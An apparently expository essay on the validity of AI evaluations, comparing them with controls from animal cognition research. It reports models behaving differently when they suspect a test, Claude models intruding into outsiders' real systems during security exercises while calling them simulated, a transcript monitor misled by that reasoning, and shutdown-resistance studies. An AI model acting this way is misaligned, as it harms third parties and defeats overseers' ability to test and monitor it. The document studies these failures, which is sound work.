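With 150 requests, the difference between two of these figures has a standard error of at most 5.8 points. Some of the smaller drops may therefore be noise, but the large changes are real, and they go in different directions. QwQ and Distill-Qwen became more willing to forge documents when the signal was stronger, as if nothing were at stake. Qwen3 became about twice as willing when the signal was weaker, as if suspecting a test had restrained it. *T* − *U* is positive for the first two models and negative for Qwen3, so a test would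 err in opposite directions for them.

In the unedited column, all three models forged documents for invented universities nearly twice as often as for real ones. A safety test full of invented names may therefore make a model look more dangerous than it is.

The usual objection to steering is that it may change more than the targeted belief. Abdelnabi and Salem located their signal partly with sentences in which a model writes that it might be in a test and that it will refuse. Weakening that signal could therefore weaken refusal directly, which would explain Qwen3's result without reference to any belief about tests. They acknowledge that their probe mixes related ideas, including that a scenario is hypothetical and so has no real consequences.

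*Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau, 2026) gives another reason for doubt. In six open models, the internal signal on a given prompt barely predicted whether the model would mention a test. The rank correlation never exceeded 0.19, and in four of the six models a random direction predicted this better. Yet steering four of the models along the signal increased remarks about testing by 0.2 to 1.5 points on a scale from 0 to 3. So a direction can make a model talk about tests even if it normally plays little part in such talk. Strong steering also degraded the output, and at some settings Qwen3-32B returned nothing.

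These experiments are strong evidence that test-related context changes what some models do. They don't give a size or direction that a tester could use to correct a score, and this has already affected real evaluations. According to Anthropic's account, quoted in Abdelnabi's slides *The Challenge of Test Awareness in AI Evaluation*, Apollo examined early versions of Claude Opus 4.6 in January 2026 and found no egregious misbehaviour, but the models made so many remarks about testing that Apollo declined to give a formal assessment.

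### Tests against real use

These experiments all compare one artificial situation with another. Checking the argument's conclusion requires data from real use, which few people outside the AI companies have.

OpenAI has made such a comparison with a method it calls Deployment Simulation. Its researchers take recent conversations with users, remove the last reply and have a new model write another. They count undesired behaviours in the new replies to forecast how common each will be after release, then release the model and count again. In a study of GPT-5.4, they looked at behaviours whose frequency in real use changed by a factor of at least 1.5. The simulation predicted the direction of the change 92% of the time, compared with 54% for a set of deliberately challenging prompts, which is only slightly better than chance.

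This is good evidence that hard, artificial prompts can give a misleading picture of ordinary use, but weaker evidence that recognising the test is the reason. A model that never suspected a test could produce the same 54%, because the challenging prompts also differ from ordinary conversations in topic and difficulty.

### When a model takes real systems for a simulation

The formula also contains *f*, the share of real situations that a model takes for tests, and in 2026 that kind of mistake did harm. Anthropic reported in July that Claude models had broken into real organisations' systems during security exercises. In September Anthropic published *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, which adds a fourth incident. In each exercise the model had to find a hidden piece of information on a fictional network, and the instructions said that it had no internet access.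 A configuration mistake had left the internet connected. Over seven runs, four models got into systems that belonged to outsiders. (An incident at UK AISI was different. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), the testers there had provided internet access deliberately.)

Anthropic at first described the incidents as closer to operational failures because the models repeatedly called the internet a simulation in their reasoning. In September it withdrew that explanation and wrote that it should not have inferred so much about what Claude believed from what Claude said. It now attributes the incidents to biased reasoning, in which a model interprets evidence in whatever way lets it continue, and to recklessness in pursuing the task.

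The main evidence for bias concerns Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic showed fresh copies of the model each piece of output from the incident, one at a time, and asked whether it came from a real system. The copies classified 79% of the pieces as probably real, whereas the model's reasoning during the incident had clearly labelled about 1% as real. The comparison is not quite fair, because the copies had to answer a question that the original model often didn't address. But even among the steps where the original did answer it, it classified fewer than 2% as real.

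The copies also hadn't read the instructions, which said that there was no internet. A model that trusts its instructions has good reason to expect a simulation at first, so the apparatus was at fault in this respect. The instructions become a weaker excuse as contrary evidence accumulates, and Mythos 5 never checked systematically. An internal research model ran lengthy checks and still reached the wrong conclusion. When Anthropic replayed that part of the run, the model reached the same conclusion 75% of the time.

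In experiments directly relevant to the second premise, Anthropic then edited the records of three incidents and let the models continue from the edited versions.

| Model | What Anthropic added | What changed |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | Signs that the network was real | It said so much more often (11% to 88%) but went ahead about as often (roughly 45%) |
| Mythos 5 | A plain statement that the target was on the public internet | It never went ahead by the same route |
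| Internal research model | An opening thought that the situation was real | It backed off within ten steps in 100% of replays, up from 5.5% |
| Opus 4.7 | A record of the target as an established business | It continued about as often (67%, from 69%) |
| Opus 4.7 | A notice that access was not permitted | It continued much less often (23%) |

A large change in what Mythos 5 said about reality had no visible effect on what it did until the evidence was unambiguous. For the research model, the inserted thought determined whether it stopped. As a control, Anthropic inserted a neutral opening thought, which stopped the model in only 14% of replays. Opus 4.7 had already recognised that its target was real but assumed that it was allowed to attack, so the evidence that mattered was about permission. A tester who had measured only whether these models could tell real systems from simulated ones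 would have predicted the behaviour of just one of the three.

Anthropic cautions that these replays start partway through a run, so a model may continue an action just because it was already doing it. A reminder of the permitted targets stopped Mythos 5 in 90% of replays when it came right before the next step, but in only 40% when it came three steps earlier.

Anthropic also built a simulated version of the exercise. Mythos 5 did something severely harmful in 82% of runs, Claude Opus 5 in 31% and Claude Mythos 5.1 in 33%. The two newer models did so only after writing that the environment was fake. Because this was true, the figures are hard to interpret. A model that attacks companies because it has correctly identified them as invented may be harmless in use, in which case the test overstates the danger. However, Mythos 5 had made much the same claim about real companies.

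The mistake may come from a high base rate of simulations in training, the reverse of the low base rate discussed earlier. Anthropic notes that many of its training environments are simulations, so its models may have learned to assume they are in one whenever they are unsure. That assumption is reasonable during training but not afterwards.

Anthropic's pre-release tests gave no warning because Anthropic had never run an exercise that mixed signs of reality with signs of simulation and had no solution within the rules. Recognition does not explain this, because if a model takes both a test and the real situation for a simulation, *r* and *f* are equal and the test should predict its behaviour well.

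### Making tests more realistic

Removing the clues, which lowers *r*, works to some extent. Abdelnabi's slides quote Anthropic as finding that scores for evaluation awareness were about 25% higher without a filter that removes obviously unrealistic test queries. But testers may need to work on the task more than the setting. *Toward Dealing with Unverbalized Eval Awareness* reports that awareness in several open models depended on whether the task was plausible, not on how realistic the scenario was, and disappeared when the researchers removed instructions that prompted the model to reflect on its own thinking.

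A test also has to seem realistic to the model, whose information may be out of date. Hobbhahn describes a test that involved a successor to OpenAI's o4-mini. The model treated names such as o4 and o5 as fake and GPT-5 as the only possible next model, so the testers changed the scenario to match this mistake. Hobbhahn's larger worry is that each fix may only make the model's awareness of being tested less visible.

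Developers can also work on the other factor, *T* − *U*, by training models to behave the same way whether or not they suspect a test. Anthropic trained a version of Mythos 5 on more tasks that could not be finished properly and rewarded it for stopping. Its average score for biased reasoning was about 2.8 on a scale where 10 is worst, against 4.1 for the released model. But the score comes from simulated scenarios, so it is as open to doubt as any other test. According to Hobbhahn, some of the alignment training in the Apollo and OpenAI study at least doubled the model's remarks about being evaluated. If such training makes a model both better behaved and better at spotting tests, developers cannot tell from an improved score how much of the improvement carries over to real use.

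### Tests built from real traffic

Replaying real conversations removes most artificial clues because real people wrote the requests. But the earlier replies in each conversation still come from an older model, and Li and colleagues found that the source of the replies affects how realistic a conversation seems.

A bigger limitation is that the sample can miss rare events. If a model does something dangerous once in 100,000 conversations, a sample of 100,000 has a 37% chance of containing no example. The conversations also come from users of the previous model, who may not yet have asked for things that a more capable model could do. OpenAI therefore still uses its harder, artificial tests for situations that rarely occur in ordinary traffic.

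Outside testers also lack access to the conversations, which are private. To test a public substitute, OpenAI had five of its models write new replies to about 100,000 conversations from WildChat, a public collection, and compared the results with recent private traffic. The two may not match, because people chose to share the WildChat conversations and the ways people use AI have since changed.

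### Watching ordinary use

Observing a model in ordinary use, like recording a mouse in its home cage, avoids having to infer its behaviour in use from its behaviour in a test. Of these remedies, only this one can reveal situations nobody thought to test. However, the first failure observed may already have hurt someone, so observation can supplement testing before release but not replace it.

Observation also depends on who or what reads the records. Anthropic ran one of its monitors, a language model that reviews transcripts afterwards, on the Mythos 5 incident. The monitor flagged only about 1% of the monitored model's actions, because it relied on that model's statements that everything was simulated. When Anthropic removed the reasoning and left the actions and their results, the monitor flagged about half of the actions.

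## How far the comparison between animals and AI agents holds

Once Anthropic had removed the model's reasoning from the record, its monitor had to judge from actions and their results alone. Animal testers are always in that position, and they have spent more than a century learning how an apparatus can mislead them. Several researchers argue that AI testers should borrow their methods. The argument runs as follows:

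1. People who test animals and people who test AI models both infer a hidden property, such as memory or honesty, from behaviour in an apparatus.
2. In both fields, features of the apparatus that have nothing to do with that property can drive the behaviour.
3. So the controls that exposed artifacts in animal tests are worth using on models.

Nothing in it requires models to think or feel as animals do. Replacing a valve shows whether a subject depends on that valve, whatever kind of subject it is. The objections attack different parts of the argument:

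| Objection | What it attacks |
|---|---|
| A model can play many characters, so it may have no stable tendencies to measure | The premise that behaviour reveals a hidden property |
| A feature that misled animals may not affect a model | The premise that irrelevant features drive behaviour, as applied to one particular test |
| Language models are too unlike animals | The step from the premises to the conclusion |
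| Models change too quickly for slow, careful controls | The claim that the controls are worth their cost |
| Ordinary experimental design already includes these controls | The need to mention animals at all |

### Principles taken from animal research

The most detailed proposal is *Position* (Rane, Kirkman and colleagues, 2025), which sets out five principles for testing language models. Melanie Mitchell, who studies abstraction and analogy in people and machines, gives six principles in *On Evaluating Cognitive Capabilities in Machines (and Other "Alien" Intelligences)*, based on a talk at the NeurIPS machine learning conference in 2025. She draws on research with babies as well as animals, and the two lists largely agree.

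| Rane and colleagues | Mitchell | Example from animals |
|---|---|---|
| Design controls as an opponent would | Doubt every hypothesis, including your own | Chimpanzees that matched pictures over 90% of the time had learned 17 separate rules, not the idea of matching |
| Vary the stimuli | Test new variations of each item | A study of counting in macaques used seven sets of images, so that size or area could not stand in for number |
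| Study the kinds of failure | Analyse failures and value negative results | Pigeons and macaques confuse neighbouring items in a series more often than distant ones |
| Separate behaviour from mechanism | Be curious about mechanism | Meerkats give their pups injured prey, which works as teaching whatever the adults know about the pups |
| Meet the subject where it is | Separate performance from competence | An able animal may fail because it fears new things |
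| | Watch for your own habit of seeing human traits | A monkey that seems to smile is terrified |

Voudouris, Cheke and Schulz (2025), in *Bringing comparative cognition approaches to AI systems*, stress that a bad test can make a subject look less or more capable than it is. Dogs once seemed unable to keep track of a hidden reward, but they had been following the container that the experimenter used to move it. Language models similarly seemed poor at adding large numbers. They read a long number in chunks of several digits, and the chunks of two numbers may not line up. Grouping the digits from the right made their sums much more accurate. Image-recognition programs, by contrast, seemed to match people but failed on pictures with changes too small for a person to see.

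Voudouris and colleagues also hold that cognition can arise in systems built in many different ways, perhaps including computers. A tester can reject that idea and still accept their advice about controls.

*Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues, 2025), from UK AISI, draws its lessons from flawed attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach apes sign language. Several teams collected impressive moments, such as the chimpanzee Washoe signing "water bird" at a swan, without asking how often such combinations would occur by chance. Herbert Terrace then recorded and counted the exchanges between a chimpanzee named Nim and his trainers, and found that the trainers had been prompting the signs.

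Summerfield and colleagues see similar weaknesses in research on *scheming*, in which an AI system secretly pursues goals that people did not intend. In some studies, researchers tell a model both to complete a task and to shut itself down, then report how often it stays on. Summerfield and colleagues propose, but do not run, a control that keeps the conflict without the threat of shutdown, such as telling the model to recommend one dessert and also telling it that another is better. If the model wavers just as often, the shutdown result is poor evidence of a wish to survive.

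They also raise the main difficulty with inferring a hidden property from behaviour. A model can take on many roles, just as an actor who plays a gangster may be gentle offstage. This is a serious problem for tests of tendencies but matters less for tests of ability, since an actor who performs a sonata on stage really can play the piano. A tester of tendencies can still measure something definite by stating the instructions and setting along with the result, but the claim is then about the model in that role.

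### An old animal test given to GPT-4o

Rane and colleagues tried out their principles by testing OpenAI's GPT-4o on *transitive inference*, which means working out from "A is bigger than B" and "B is bigger than C" that A is bigger than C. Researchers have also studied this ability in animals from rats to wasps.

| Task | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Short series of letters | 100% |
| Seven animals, listed from largest to smallest | 97% |
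| Seven strings of random characters | 92% |
| Seven animals, listed in the wrong order of size | 78% |
| Seven words whose order the model had to learn from feedback | 40% |

With real animals in the right order, GPT-4o could answer from its knowledge of their sizes. With random strings, it could not use that knowledge, and its score fell by only 5 points. Reversing the list of animals made the knowledge misleading, much as Shepard did by moving pieces of floor in his maze, and the score fell by 19. These results show that GPT-4o was mostly following the order in the prompt but that its knowledge of animals interfered, neither of which was clear from the first score alone.

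The last task copies a standard animal procedure. GPT-4o saw two words at a time, chose one, and learned whether the choice was correct. The six pairs of neighbouring words in the series each came up ten times, and the model learned them within three to five trials. Rane and colleagues then paired words that had never appeared together, leaving out the first word in the series, which had always been correct, and the last, which had always been wrong. GPT-4o did no better than guessing, and the researchers concluded that it had no general ability to make transitive inferences.

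That conclusion is too strong. Unlike the lists, this task omitted the word "bigger", spread the information over 60 trials and gave feedback instead of statements, so the drop could have several causes. Feedback on neighbouring pairs also does not establish that the words form a single order. In rock, paper, scissors, for example, paper beats rock and rock beats scissors, but paper does not beat scissors. *Relational reasoning and inductive bias in transformers and large language models* (Geerts, Liu and colleagues, 2025) points out that the right answer for distant pairs is ambiguous in this kind of training, so the test shows what a system tends to assume, not what it can do.

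An obvious next step is to tell the model that the words form a single order, while changing nothing else. Geerts and colleagues ran a related test on seven language models, using written lists of relations. All but the smallest model did better when asked to imagine the items on a number line than when asked to imagine them on a circle.

Like people, pigeons and macaques, GPT-4o also did better on all the lists with items that were further apart. This similarity is weak evidence that they share a mechanism, because any system that gives each item an approximate rank will confuse neighbours more often than distant items.

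### Right answers with the wrong rule

Applying Mitchell's principle of looking for mechanisms changed how a score was interpreted. ConceptARC is a set of puzzles in which the solver sees pairs of coloured grids, works out the rule that turns one into the other and applies it to a new grid. In *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning* (2025), Mitchell's group tested people and three models: OpenAI's o3, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4. They asked for the rule in words as well as the answer, and judged each rule by hand.

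When the models produced the right grid, they gave the intended rule about 70% of the time, while people did so about 90% of the time. In one puzzle about horizontal and vertical shapes, o3 stated a rule that did not fit the examples but happened to yield the correct grid.

Some of the odd rules came from the apparatus. The models received the grids as text, with a number for each colour, and Gemini based one rule on the numbers themselves, which people looking at colours never see. The models scored much lower when they received pictures instead. But they sometimes stated the right rule and then failed to carry it out, for example because they misjudged the size of the grid. Accuracy could thus overstate a model's grasp of the puzzles when the grids are text and understate it when they are pictures.

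The method depends on the stated rule being the one the model used. Mitchell argues that it was, because the rules nearly always described the grids the models produced, even when those grids were wrong. But a model could have found its grid in some other way and then described it. The gap between 70% and 90% may also be partly due to the format, since people worked from colours and the models worked from numbers.

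### Controls that are easier with a model

Animal experimenters cannot undo a trial, and many of their designs exist to get around this. Pavlov's dogs, for example, salivated at a tone after hearing it many times with food. They might have linked the tone with food, or frequent feeding might make dogs salivate more. Comparing them with a second dog fed without the tone would help, but that dog may naturally salivate more. *Position* recommends giving each dog two tones, only one of which comes with food.

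A tester can copy an AI model at any point and run each copy under a different condition, so individual differences and earlier trials don't confound the comparison. Anthropic replayed the security incidents this way. A tester can also repeat the changed condition as often as the budget allows, whereas the valve test on mice was useful only until the mice learned the new valves. Outside testers have less control because the company that hosts a model may alter it.

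Changing only one thing is also easier in a text than in a maze. *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology* (Lin, 2025) cites a test of whether GPT-4 could follow a character's false beliefs. GPT-4 was right 97.5% of the time when an object was *in* a box and never right when the object was *on* the box. Guessing would have produced some right answers, so the score of zero suggests that the model kept giving the answer that suited the original story.

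Researchers can also inspect and alter what happens inside a model. Geerts and colleagues trained small two-layer networks, built like language models, to put seven images in order. Some networks trained on a single fixed order, while others got a new order each time and had to infer it from neighbouring pairs in the input. Both kinds learned the neighbouring pairs, but only the networks trained on a fixed order could reliably compare images further apart in the order.

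In the networks that failed, Geerts and colleagues found components that located the matching pair in the input and copied its label. When they switched off most of the second layer, accuracy depended on how strongly the remaining components did this matching. The networks had not built a ranking. Neuroscientists can also silence neurons, but they cannot do so in thousands of identical copies of one brain, as researchers can with a network.

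GPT-4o's results with the seven words look the same from the outside. It did well on pairs it had seen and guessed on the rest. It may also have been matching and copying, but the resemblance isn't enough to conclude that. Geerts and colleagues studied the internals of only their small networks, and they describe those of large language models on such tasks as still opaque. Readings of internal activity also need their own controls, as Devbunova's format-detecting probes showed.

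### Controls that wear out

Unlike a rat, a language model may have been trained on text about the test it is given, including the test itself, discussions of it and the published controls for it. Curtis's thesis may be in that training data. Mitchell adds that a model need not have seen the exact question, because it can piece together an answer from similar ones. Even Bugaud's text versions of rodent tests follow published procedures that may be described in a model's training data.

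A control can therefore stop working on AI models once somebody publishes it, whereas Shepard's swapped floor would work as well on rats today as it did in the 1920s. If a later model handles the object on the box correctly, it may have become better at following beliefs, or it may have learned the answer to that particular trick question.

Some controls last longer because a tester can keep producing new versions of them. Melanie Mitchell and Martha Lewis tested GPT models on puzzles such as "if abc changes to abd, what does pqrs change to?", then shuffled the alphabet or replaced its letters with symbols. People did about as well as before, while the models did substantially worse. There are too many possible shuffles for a model to memorise, though it can learn the general idea of a shuffled alphabet.

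Developers also replace models faster than researchers can study them carefully. Mitchell describes a dispute that began in 2007, when a study found that babies preferred a puppet that helped another puppet up a hill to one that pushed it down. In 2012, another group reported that the babies preferred whichever scene had a puppet bouncing in it. The first study's lead author replied in 2015, and in 2024 a replication in 37 laboratories found no significant preference for the helper. The question was still worth settling after 17 years because babies had not changed. Newer models have already replaced GPT-4o and the three models in the ConceptARC study, so those results may not describe the models people use now.

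Summerfield and colleagues concede that the comparison with apes fails on this point, because including every possible control could delay an AI study until its results no longer matter. They still think AI researchers currently put too much weight on speed. Building the controls into the evaluation harness would partly solve the problem, since the harness would run them automatically on each new model. But reusing the same items makes it more likely that a model has trained on them, so the harness should generate new items from a fixed recipe.

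### What counts as one subject

Running a model sixteen times is more like testing one mouse sixteen times, with its memory erased between tests, than like testing sixteen mice of one strain, each with its own history. The runs show how that model behaves and how much its behaviour varies, but not how other models would behave. Lin warns against treating the runs as separate participants, a mistake known as *pseudoreplication*.

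The cost of this mistake depends on how much models differ. Let *m* be the number of runs of each model, and let ρ be the share of the variation between individual results that comes from differences between models. For a claim about models in general,

equivalent number of independent results = total runs ÷ (1 + (*m* − 1) × ρ)

Suppose that ρ is 0.1 and a tester can afford 300 runs. A hundred runs of each of three models are worth

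300 ÷ (1 + 99 × 0.1) ≈ 28 independent results

while ten runs of each of 30 models are worth about 158. With only three models, even unlimited runs would be worth no more than 3 ÷ 0.1, or 30.

The formula is still too generous because it treats the models as independent, and *Theoretical and Methodological Framework for Studying Texts Produced by Large Language Models* (2024) points out that they are not. Developers train on much of the same text, so thirty models may share a weakness that looks like a general fact about AI.

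Models in the same family are more like relatives than members of an inbred strain. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (2025) traced family trees among 1.86 million models on Hugging Face, a site where developers share them. Related models resembled one another, but their traits also changed from one generation to the next. A result for one Qwen model may therefore not hold for another of a different size or date. Exact copies of one model are more alike than any inbred mice, but they are not separate individuals.

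The statistics of strain-by-laboratory interactions still apply to models and scaffolds, because the calculation doesn't involve genes. But the tester has to decide what counts as part of the agent, a question that rarely arises with a mouse. *Machine Psychometrics* (2026) lists training, interface, tools, memory and instructions among the things that can change an agent's apparent character, so the tester has to consider more than the scaffold.

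### Whether the argument needs animals

Lin's workflow for testing language models largely overlaps with the principles of Rane and colleagues but doesn't rely on animal research. Lin advises researchers to vary the wording, control the format and position of the answers, decide in advance what counts as one observation, and limit their claims to what they tested. These rules come from psychometrics, the theory of psychological measurement, and from the theory of causal inference. Even the two AI examples that Voudouris and colleagues give, about arithmetic and image recognition, come from machine learning papers. Cursor found its leaked fixes by reading logs and closing the network, which doesn't require knowledge of animal behavior.

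The sceptics are right that the logic of controls belongs to no particular science, since a control is a comparison in which one thing changes. Animal research adds a long record of controls that failed, such as Watson's removal of one sense at a time and the first blinders used on Clever Hans.

Tests meant to be rigorous have also underestimated animals because the apparatus did not suit them. According to an essay in the magazine Asterisk, gibbons seemed unable to use tools laid on the ground, because their hands suit branches and are bad at picking things up from a flat surface. They readily used tools hung from a branch. Elephants at first failed to recognise themselves in mirrors that were too small. An AI tester who knows only the story of Clever Hans will look for flaws in the test when an agent succeeds, but may overlook flaws that cause an agent to fail.

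An analogy can suggest where to look for an artifact but cannot show that one is present. Some animal artifacts have no close counterpart in models. For example, an animal may need time to get over its fear of a pump, but a model does not. Other artifacts have a counterpart that behaves differently. The same essay compares the hanging tools to the instruction "Let's think step by step", which helped GPT-3 with mathematical word problems by giving it room to work through them, but the same kind of instruction lowered a different model's score in Bugaud's rodent tests.
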